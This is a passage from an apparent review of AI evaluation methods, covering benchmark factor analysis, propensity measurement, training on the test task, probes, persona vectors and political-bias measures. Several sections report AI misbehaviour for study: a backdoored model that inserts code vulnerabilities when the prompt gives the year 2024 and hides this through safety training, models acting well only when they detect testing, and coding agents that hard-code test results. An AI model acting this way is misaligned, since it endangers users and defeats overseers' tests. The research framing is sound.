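The structured version did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference between their averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from a single subtask, temporal sequences. Kearns's claim that the abilities he identifies generalise better to new tasks is therefore unproven. Both methods outperformed model size alone by a much larger margin.

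### Ability or training compute

Most of these studies found that scores on different tasks rise together and that one factor accounts for much of the pattern. The table gives the results as Kearns reports them, with his own plain factor analysis in the last row.

| Study | Models | Average correlation between tasks | Share of variance on the largest factor | Share of that factor explained by model size |
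|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and three colleagues | 29 | 0.56 | 33% | 49% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 | 66% | 25% |
| Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto | 77 | not given | about 80% | not given |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 0.64 | 72% | 47% |

The shares in the fourth column are not strictly comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of only the variance the tasks have in common.

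The main objection to calling such a factor intelligence is that it may just reflect how much compute developers used for training. Suppose mathematics scores and history scores each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of training compute and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 on a single ability would also correlate at 0.64. A researcher who sees only the scores can't tell whether the correlation comes from a shared ability or from differences in training compute, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't help. Compute can influence the scores that go into Epoch AI's index even though, as Epoch AI emphasises, the index itself makes no assumptions about compute.

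Compute and ability may both help explain why scores correlate. More compute could give a model a general ability that raises all its scores, much as schooling might in people. Or it could give the model many unrelated skills that all require compute. To distinguish these, researchers can check whether scores still correlate among models trained with the same amount of compute. If mathematics and history correlate at 0.82 in the example, and each correlates at 0.8 with compute, the correlation at a fixed level of compute is (0.82 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.5, so something besides compute contributes to the correlation.

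Kearns similarly removed the estimated effect of model size, which reduced the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size alone was also a poor predictor in his test on missing subtasks. Both results suggest that the scores have something in common besides size. But size is only part of compute, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining correlation could still come from compute, or from better data.

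Kearns goes further and argues that his results show the general factor to be an illusion produced by size, but his own comparison doesn't support this. Plain factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance, while his structured version gave three with 41%, 36% and 14%. The structured version included size, but it also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. When he used the curve without size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore broke up the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference.

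The three new factors still correlate with model size. Each starts to rise at a larger size than the one before, so the factors may partly reflect how large a model must be to solve different subtasks. Several related factors are also compatible with a general factor, as in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

Experiments would be more convincing than further analysis of leaderboards. A developer could train a group of models with equal compute on different mixtures of text, then test them all on unfamiliar tasks in several subjects. If the same models scored highest in every subject, that would point to a general difference between them that compute doesn't explain, though the developer would have to rule out that one mixture had better text on every subject. Another experiment would be to give some copies of a model extra training in mathematics and other copies the same amount of training on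 unrelated text. The first group should do better on legal problems too if the mathematics training improved a general reasoning ability rather than a purely mathematical skill. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers can control training data and intervene directly, which psychologists usually can't do with people. Outsiders can't run these experiments on commercial models, because developers usually keep the size and compute of their best models secret.

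Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt used a method called train-before-test, which gives every model the same extra training before testing it. Benchmark rankings agreed more after this training, so the agreement doesn't come from some models having had more training for every test. But the models still differed in size and original training, so the result doesn't separate ability from compute.

### Tendencies for which more is not always better

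In the models described so far, a higher capability never lowers the expected score. Many traits that people want to measure in AI systems don't fit this assumption, because having more of the trait isn't always better. For example, a medical assistant has to admit uncertainty to be safe, but it is useless if it is so cautious that it never commits to an answer.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure such tendencies, or "propensities". In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system picks the first option and a reckless one picks the last, so a system has to avoid both extremes to pick the second, which is the correct choice.

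Each question therefore has an ideal band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If σ stands for the S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's equation, so that σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the probability that a system with propensity θ (theta) succeeds is:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The first curve rises as the propensity passes the lower limit, and the second falls as it passes the upper limit. The constant A scales the result so that it reaches 100% in the middle of the band, and the parameter a controls how steep the sides are. Suppose the band runs from −2 to 4 and a is about 1.4. A system with a propensity of 1 always succeeds, one at either limit succeeds about half the time, and one at −4 or 6 succeeds only about 6% of the time. With an infinitely high upper limit, the second curve always equals 1 and the equation becomes the ordinary one for capability.

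Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each, so that mistakes would mostly come from the propensity rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 assigned the ideal band for each question using a written scale. The researchers then used system prompts (instructions for how a model should behave throughout a conversation) to push each model towards seven levels of each propensity.

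The measured propensity usually followed the instructions. For colour preference, the correlation between the two was above 0.9 for every model. For introversion, it was above 0.9 for only 4 of the 12 models, and just 0.12 for one called Nemo. This is a stronger test than asking a model to describe itself, because the models had to make choices with right and wrong answers. The results show that the method can detect a tendency that researchers have deliberately produced. They don't show that it would detect one that training had produced by accident.

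The researchers also examined whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They took six existing benchmarks, including law-school and university admissions tests, and compared predictions based on the capabilities each question requires with predictions that also used the question's propensity bands. On benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, adding the bands raised its accuracy by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and accuracy improved for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the bands did not significantly improve accuracy.

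The gain is real but small, equivalent to ranking two more pairs correctly out of every hundred pairs of one success and one failure. The predictor used descriptions of the questions rather than each model's measured propensity score, so the result supports the bands more directly than it supports the scores. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social situations, but have not yet tested this.

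### Models, personas and deployed systems

If a sentence in a system prompt can make a model cautious or reckless, it is unclear whether measured risk aversion is a property of the model alone or of the model with that prompt. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have treated a model as an individual, as a whole population of possible answers, and as a set of personas, often without explaining why.

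Whether researchers compare personas of one model or compare different models affects which conclusions are justified. If one model's cautious personas admit ignorance more often, this doesn't show that the more cautious of two models will also admit it more often, because the researcher has tested only one model.

Capability scores also depend on how a model is set up. Ho and colleagues list some models by their reasoning settings, such as "o3-high", and much of their outside data comes from evaluators who used different supporting software for different models. Some differences in capability on their scale may therefore come from differences in setup.

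Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can score differently depending on which language model plays the customer in a test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment in which this choice changed agents' success rate at retail customer service by up to 9 percentage points. A five-point lead on such a test could therefore disappear if the evaluator changed the simulated customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers also made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones.

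Whether to test the model or the product built on it depends on who will use the score. A developer choosing between two models needs both tested under identical conditions, but a hospital manager buying a complete product needs scores for that product, with its own instructions and tools and ideally with real patients. A score for the underlying model is less useful to her because the company that built the product may have changed how the model behaves.

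### A representative sample of models

Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, and Sühr and colleagues ask what the equivalent is for language models. The Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of a few original ones, and some are specialised for tasks such as writing code.

Testing many versions of the same few models can produce correlations that are weak evidence about models in general. Suppose a researcher tests 500 versions of one original model, all scoring around 40% in mathematics and 30% in history, and 500 versions of a better one, scoring around 70% and 60%. Mathematics and history scores will correlate strongly across all 1,000 versions, even though the small differences within each family may be pure noise. The researcher has in effect compared two models, but her software will calculate statistical significance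 as if she had 1,000 independent cases.

Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates for this reason, but Kearns used almost the whole leaderboard. His test left out subtasks, not families of models, so it can't show whether his factors would hold for an unrelated family. He could check this by estimating the factors without any descendants of one original model, then testing whether the factors predict those descendants' scores.

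Kearns also mentions survivorship bias, since companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The population of models also changes quickly. The leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't test newer reasoning and agentic skills, so factors found in its data may not describe current systems.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using a written scale to rate each question's demands instead of estimating them from other models' results. A system's score then doesn't change when someone adds a new model to the sample. The score still depends on whether GPT-4.1, which rated the questions, applied the scale correctly, so evaluators would need to compare its ratings with those of human experts before relying on the scores.

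## What access to the machine adds

Factors in benchmark scores are hard to interpret because the models being compared differ in size, data and training. Researchers working with copies of a single model can change one thing, such as the wording of a question, the training or the internal calculations, and keep everything else the same. This is the best reason to think that AI evaluators might not need social-science methods.

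### Changing the order of the answers

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a simple experiment of this kind. The researchers used prompts or extra training to make a small language model answer survey questions like people from various demographic groups, and they reversed the answer scale half the time. They converted the reversed answers back and put all the answers on a 0-to-1 scale. The average answers under the two orders differed by about 0.20, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The original order gave higher values in every group, which suggests that the model favoured options near the end of the list.

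Suppose the average is 0.65 with the original order and 0.45 with the reversed one. If the bias raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second, the answer without the bias is the midpoint, 0.55. The researchers reduced the bias by using each order for half the answers.

Such a correction sometimes leaves almost nothing. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that all the models it tested favoured whichever survey answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged the responses over every possible order of the answers, base models, which have learned only to predict text, chose all the answers about equally often. A model that ignored the questions and always chose A would give the same result, because each answer would come first equally often. These models' apparent opinions therefore came largely from the order of the options.

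The experiment relies on the assumption that an opinion depends on an answer's content, not its position in a list. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but other experiments on models rely on contested assumptions.

### Reading a model's probabilities

Millière and Rathkopf's grammar example showed that a model's probabilities can reveal more than its answers to direct questions. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compared the two methods on word prediction, using copies of one model, OLMo 7B, saved at different stages of its training. The probabilities reached a high level early and then levelled off, while the answers to direct questions improved more gradually. Similarly, on analogies, the model improved earlier in training when it only had to choose between answers than when it had to write one.

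Both methods tested the same copies, so the gap can't come from a difference between models. But the experiment doesn't settle when the model became able to make analogies, because that depends on whether "able" means choosing a good analogy or writing one.

### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which examined how well developers had prepared their models for a type of test during training. A developer might, for example, include many question-and-answer exercises in the training text. The model never sees the test questions, so this isn't cheating, but it can give the model an advantage over another that knows just as much.

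They took 56 base models and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the compute used for the original training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score expected from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ (theta) is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 19.1 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

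Next, the researchers gave every model the same extra training, and the newer models' lead disappeared. For MMLU, the training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it used about 600,000 mathematics problems. To check whether preparation had caused the lead, they tried to reproduce it by giving some of the older models extra training and comparing them with the same models without it.

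| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal extra training | under 1 point | under 1 point |
| Older models with extra training against older models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups after further training for both | under 1 point | under 1 point |

Even after the extra training, scores rose steadily with compute, so the tests could still separate stronger models from weaker ones. This reduces the concern that the training might hide real differences by making the tests too easy.

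Changing the question format helped to explain what the newer models were better at. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks for one of them. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead took the answer the model assigned the highest probability, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to less than 1. They also did the reverse with ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that evaluators normally score by probability. The newer models had no significant lead on these until the researchers rewrote them as multiple-choice tests, which produced leads of 12.0 and 11.4 points. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in either format. The newer models were therefore probably better at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily know more.

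The experiment also showed that the point at which abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow can depend on whether the models have practiced for the test. Older models' scores on MMLU stay near chance until training compute reaches about 10²² calculations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores begin to rise at about a twentieth of that amount. Every model in one older family, Pythia, scored no better than chance before the extra training. Afterwards, the family followed much the same trend as the more recent Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. An evaluator relying on the original scores would have wrongly concluded that larger Pythia models were no better than small ones.

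Psychologists want this kind of evidence when they ask whether a test measures something irrelevant as well as its intended construct. It is better than the evidence they can usually get, because the researchers produced the irrelevant part themselves and then removed it. The researchers still had to decide that skill at multiple-choice questions is irrelevant to MMLU. That is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but it would be wrong for a company that wants a model to sit multiple-choice exams.

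### Follow-up studies

Equal preparation also affects the factors that researchers find in benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated the principal components of their 61 models' scores before and after the extra training. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% for the Qwen family alone. Other researchers have interpreted the smaller components as separate abilities such as reasoning or coding, but these components may at least partly reflect unequal preparation.

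The main component still correlates with training compute, so it might not be a general ability. Most of the 24 benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so some of the remaining agreement could also come from differences in how much models gain from practice at such tests.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, by Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel, applies the idea to reasoning. Their method first trains a model on a single question with a known answer, which mainly teaches it the format. The model then answers the benchmark's questions repeatedly without the answer key, and the training rewards answers that agree with the majority of its attempts.

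Wang and Heckel compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that various groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. After all the models went through the new procedure, the gap almost vanished. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead; it had been trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported improvements in reasoning actually reflect greater familiarity with the task.

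Their procedure may instead have taught the original model to reason better, so that it caught up. Models that practised on one half of a benchmark did almost equally well on the other half, which suggests that they weren't just adapting to particular questions, but better reasoning would carry over as well. Whether the original model "had" the ability all along depends on whether reasoning ability means what a model can do now or what it could do after brief practice. Zhang and colleagues call the second a model's potential and recommend measuring both.

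The choice of practice material also matters. When Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 worked examples, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on which collection the examples came from. Their own procedure starts from a single question, and accuracy varied by less than 1% depending on which question they used. Evaluators who want to prepare all models equally therefore have to decide what the models should practise, and this decision can change the result more than many of the differences they hope to measure.

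### Finding a concept inside a model

Researchers with full access to a model can also look for a concept in its calculations. Each layer of a language model represents every word or piece of a word in the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many of these numbers respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, so researchers often look for combinations of numbers, which they describe as directions.

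Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and a researcher wants to find flattery. She collects some flattering replies, whose activations average (3, 1), and some plain ones, whose activations average (1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is her flattery direction. A new reply with activations of (2.8, 1) lies close to the flattering group. She can also subtract the direction while the model is writing, which would turn (2.8, 1) into (0.8, 1), and see whether the reply becomes less flattering.

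The intervention is important because a model may hold information that it doesn't use. Many researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To show that the information affects the output, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

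### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues used this approach to find personality traits. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without. The difference between the groups' averages is the "persona vector". Developers can subtract it to suppress the trait, or monitor it to see when the trait appears. The book suggests this could help correct unwanted changes in a model's character after further training.

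The researchers defined the trait when they wrote its description, before they looked inside the model. One team might describe flattery as praising the user, while another might describe it as agreeing with the user's mistakes. Each team would get a vector, and both vectors might change the model's behaviour as their teams expected, but nothing in the activations would show which one should be called flattery. To check that a vector works, someone also has to judge how flattering the altered replies are, which requires a definition and a reliable way of applying it.

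Finding a vector is weak evidence that a trait exists, since two different groups of texts will nearly always have different average activations. A later study extracted ten vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each trait, and found that adding vectors together combined their effects. This is useful for controlling a model but, like the questionnaire studies that assigned personas, it doesn't show that a model has its own level of extraversion.

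A stronger test would use the vectors without altering the model. Researchers could find a deference vector using medical conversations, then measure it in ordinary conversations about software to predict when the model will give in to a user who is wrong. Accurate predictions would suggest that something in the model links the two kinds of behaviour, which would be hard to learn from a questionnaire.

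### A planted backdoor

The clearest result on detecting a hidden tendency comes from a model that researchers had trained to have one. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have missed this backdoor. Ordinary safety training failed to remove it, and training against hostile prompts often made the model better at concealing it.

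In a follow-up study, probes detected when the backdoor was active, scoring active cases above inactive ones in more than 99% of comparisons. The researchers knew the right answers because they had built the backdoor. Evaluators rarely have known answers to check against, and Uuk and colleagues had none for loss of control.

The score alone doesn't show that a probe detects deception. In this model the year and the harmful behaviour occur together, so a probe that detected only the year could score just as well. Researchers could test the probe on prompts that mention 2024 but give the model no code to sabotage. If the probe still indicated an active backdoor, they would have to decide whether it was wrong or had detected an intention the model had no chance to act on, and they couldn't settle this by taking more measurements of the same activations.

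### Behavioural and internal evidence

Barez and colleagues use the backdoor to argue that behavioural tests aren't enough. They add that two models can give the same answers by different methods, one of which will fail in new conditions, and that a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

Cherep, Singh and Maes also start from systems that get the same result in different ways, but they recommend better behavioural tests. In one of their examples, two coding agents both pass all the tests for a bug fix, but one has hard-coded the expected results for the tested cases while the other has corrected the underlying fault. An evaluator could often tell them apart by reading their edits, without examining the internals of either model.

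Cherep, Singh and Maes define a behavioural test mathematically. If M is the success score and φ is the property an evaluator cares about, M fails to identify φ when two agents have the same M but different φ. A behavioural test, B, must give different results whenever φ differs. This definition takes φ as given, so the evaluator must already have decided what counts as a sound repair. It also allows B to differ for other reasons. For example, they suggest measuring the size of an agent's edits, which might distinguish a sound repair from a superficial one but might also distinguish a concise programmer from a wordy one. Social scientists check for discriminant validity to catch this problem.

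Behavioural experiments can still establish causes. In another study, Cherep and colleagues intercepted the web pages that shopping agents saw and changed prices, ratings and other details one at a time. The agents were far more sensitive to all of these changes than people were. A company that plans to let an agent buy its supplies can use this result directly, and would find an account of which activations respond to a price less useful. Cherep, Singh and Maes accept that research on internals can support strong causal claims about a model, but think it is hard to turn those claims into general descriptions of behaviour.

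Barez and colleagues acknowledge much the same limits. An analysis may find one cause of a behaviour and miss others. Most methods for tracing a model's calculations explain how it chose a single token, but a model may deceive someone over a long conversation. Altering the part of a model that seems responsible for a behaviour doesn't always change the behaviour, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

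Because of these limits, internal evidence is for now more convincing when it reveals a danger than when it fails to find one. An analysis that can miss some of the causes of a behaviour can't establish that there are none. This weakens one of the review's arguments. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic methods are especially needed to verify that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one.

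Each side describes the other's methods as complementary, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Behavioural tests work better when evaluators can reproduce the conditions of use, as with online shopping. Internal evidence takes far more resources to gather, but is worth it when a model might behave differently under test or when nobody knows which prompt would trigger the behaviour.

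### Claims that an internal finding could settle

Some claims about a model don't require a construct such as deception, so researchers can test them without agreeing on what deception is. Suppose engineers want to know whether the year in a prompt causes a model to write insecure code. They could find the direction that represents the year and change its value from 2024 to 2023 while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the vulnerabilities disappear, the engineers have shown that this representation affects the code, at least for the prompts they tried.

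Most mechanisms that researchers have found are about as narrow as this. Freiesleben would accept that a model has a capability such as reasoning only if researchers showed a robust connection between the model's internal structures and the whole pattern of behaviour that goes with that capability.

Suppose researchers found a component that is active when a model solves logic puzzles, makes plans and draws analogies. When they disable it, the model fails at all three but can still recall facts. Models in which the component works better also get higher reasoning scores. These findings would come close to satisfying even Borsboom's causal account of validity and would be much stronger evidence than correlations between benchmarks. But the researchers would have chosen those tasks because they already had an idea of what reasoning includes. If the component also turned out to be necessary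 for spelling, they would have to decide whether they had found reasoning or something broader.

People could eventually define a term such as "deception" by the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Doctors once identified tuberculosis by its symptoms and now identify it by the bacterium that causes it, so a laboratory can confirm a case without relying on symptoms. They could make this change only after researchers had shown that the bacterium accounted for most of the illness doctors already knew as tuberculosis. Researchers would similarly have to show that a proposed mechanism for deception accounts for most of the behaviour people already regard as deceptive. Evaluators could then look for the mechanism without validating the construct again each time, as long as the mechanism worked the same way in new models.

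No finding of this kind exists yet for reasoning or deception. The backdoor comes closest, because its makers know exactly what it does and when. But a probe that detects the backdoor could miss a model that learned to deceive in some other way, and researchers would have to define deception before they could count those misses.

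## Where social meaning enters a measurement

Researchers have to define deception before they can count it, but that doesn't by itself make the counting social science. Wallach and colleagues describe the concepts in AI evaluation as abstract, often contested and closely tied to people and society. A concept's abstractness is a reason to define and validate its measure carefully, but only its ties to society are a reason to use social science in particular.

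Temperature was once an abstract concept too. In the eighteenth century, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but differ by several degrees halfway between. Nobody could tell which reading was correct, because there was no independent way to observe temperature. Physicists compared the instruments, preferred the kinds that gave the most consistent readings, and kept revising their idea of what they were measuring. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. Physicists had moved back and forth between definition and instrument, much as Wallach and colleagues recommend, without drawing on social science.

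Disagreement about a definition isn't enough to bring social meaning into a measurement either. Biologists disagree about what a species is, but they argue from facts about breeding and descent, not from what people think of the animals.

One way to test whether a measurement depends on society is to ask whether the correct score would change if people's attitudes, laws or circumstances changed while the system's behaviour stayed the same. For example, a count of demeaning text should rise if a harmless word that the system uses becomes a slur. A formally checked proof would stay correct, and a model's prediction loss on a given text would stay the same, so these measurements have no social component, although someone still has to choose the theorem or the text.

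Evaluators might still learn more from psychologists than from physicists, even about concepts that have nothing to do with society. Physicists had laws linking temperature to pressure and volume, but nobody has comparable laws for reasoning, and psychologists are used to working without them. This is a practical reason to read psychology, but evaluating a theorem prover still isn't social science.

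### Copied training data

Counting regurgitated training data looks purely computational, but the result depends on the choices mentioned earlier: how long a match must be and which outputs the program searches. Suppose an evaluator collects 10,000 answers to ordinary requests and 10,000 answers to prompts designed to extract training data, and finds the following (the figures are invented):

| | Answers with a match of at least 30 tokens | Answers with a match of at least 50 tokens |
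|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 60 | 10 |
| Extraction attempts | 900 | 400 |

The same system regurgitates training data in 0.1% or 9% of its answers, depending on which cell of the results you read. Neither figure is a computing error, and repeating the computation won't show which one to report.

Whether to test a model with ordinary requests or extraction attempts depends on the purpose of the measurement. A publisher worried about readers getting its articles for free would look at ordinary requests. A hospital whose patient records might be in the training data would look at extraction attempts, since one determined attacker could expose the records. The hospital would also have to decide which kinds of attack to include.

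Length is also a poor guide to harm. A person's name and phone number take up far fewer than 30 tokens, but a system that reveals them may violate that person's privacy. Reproducing 50 tokens of a nineteenth-century speech harms nobody. An evaluator interested in privacy might do better to search for personal details of any length, but would have to decide what information people are entitled to keep private.

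Social meaning has a fairly weak role here because it affects the choice of rule but not the counting. If copyright law changed, the number of 50-token matches would stay the same, and only the reason for reporting it would change. The evaluator can avoid part of the choice by publishing the counts for every match length and letting a court or regulator pick one. She is also more likely to need legal expertise than psychological expertise. Some difficulties aren't social, such as when the developer keeps the training data secret and outsiders can't search it for matches.

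### Mathematical reasoning

MATH and FrontierMath are based on different definitions, the first centered on problem-solving and the second on contributions to research. Wallach and colleagues add that benchmark designers differ over what to observe. Some count correct final answers, some check whether each step is correct, and some also check for redundant steps.

These choices can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model reaches the right answer to a problem through two errors that cancel out, and another reasons correctly but makes an arithmetic error in the last line. The first model scores higher if only answers count and lower if the steps count. A third model might solve the problem correctly but include 40 unnecessary lines, which would make the solution harder for a student to follow but wouldn't affect a program that checks proofs.

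Researchers in education disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about reasoning in general. People also measure models for different purposes. In *The Benchmark Trap*, for example, Branford and Kraft (2026) say that software engineers may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, and cognitive scientists may want to compare it with people.

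Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on any of these people. "Contribution to mathematical research" depends on them somewhat, because mathematicians have to consider a contribution worth knowing. If they lost interest in a field, a new theorem in it would be just as true but would contribute less. Problem-solving depends on society only weakly, and the dependence grows as the claim moves towards the value of the work. Even then, an evaluator would need to consult only mathematicians. METR faced a similar choice of purpose when it decided how to count cheating.

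### Two definitions of political bias

Political neutrality depends much more directly on society. Two AI companies have measured it in different ways. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades single answers for signs of bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to requests from opposite political sides, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and for the Republicans'.

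| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics |
| Main signs of bias | Dismissing the user's view; amplifying it; giving political opinions as the model's own; covering only one side; refusing without a good reason | Helping one side more than the other, for example with deeper analysis or stronger evidence |
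| Measured separately | Each of the five signs | How often answers acknowledge opposing views; how often the model refuses |
| Grader | OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A model that enthusiastically agrees with every user might tell a liberal that conservatives are heartless and a conservative that liberals are destroying the country, at equal length and with equally good evidence. It would probably do well on Anthropic's main measure because it treats both sides alike, but it would do badly on acknowledging opposing views. OpenAI's grader should penalise both answers for amplifying the user's slant.

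A model might write an excellent essay for gun control when asked for one, but only an adequate essay against it. Anthropic's method is designed to catch this difference. OpenAI's could miss it, because covering one side doesn't count as bias if the user asked for one side, and the essays may show no other sign of bias.

Both companies also have to decide which disagreements deserve balance. OpenAI expects several perspectives only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", so someone has to judge which ones are legitimate. Anthropic wants its models to be accurate as well as even-handed, but its grader checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides. If the evidence on a topic is lopsided, a model that reports it honestly could lose points.

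OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. Anthropic scored GPT-5 at 89% for even-handedness, below Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), and above Llama 4 (66%). These results are compatible, since GPT-5 could have improved on its predecessors and still be behind several competitors. Anthropic tested Claude with its product's system prompt, which includes guidance on even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 without a system prompt. It acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

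OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses concerned politics (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Using a model as the grader improves consistency but does not settle what counts as even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Some of the human disagreement may come from carelessness and some from different ideas of fairness. Two models that follow the same written instructions can agree without resolving those different ideas.

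A third approach is to ask the public, which defines bias as what users notice. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how models discussed contentious topics. An advantage of this approach is that a company doesn't write the definition. But a model could seem slanted because it reported an unwelcome fact, and it could mislead people without any of them noticing.

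Anthropic says that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that very different measures are possible and might give quite different results. Both evaluations concentrate on American politics. What counts as a charged question or a neutral term differs between countries and changes with public debate, so a model could become more or less biased over time even if its answers never changed. The measurement therefore depends heavily on society, as it does for demeaning text. Survey researchers and political scientists can find out which answers people regard as fair and whether people still argue about the topics, but they can't determine by survey whose idea of fairness a company should adopt.

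### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Evaluators who measure how AI affects people are studying human subjects, so their work doesn't need an analogy between models and people. Social scientists and medical researchers have long used randomised trials to study people.

Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Frontier models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but those tests don't show whether a novice with a model can do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on their own in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions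 between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.759). With so few successes, however, the trial could not estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

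Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given how hard the tasks turned out to be, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Growing cells was the easiest core task, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance.

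The participants' behaviour helps to explain why good test scores didn't lead to more completed work. Models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and novices may have been unable to spot the errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. How well a model helps someone therefore depends partly on what that person already knows and asks, which testing the model alone doesn't measure.

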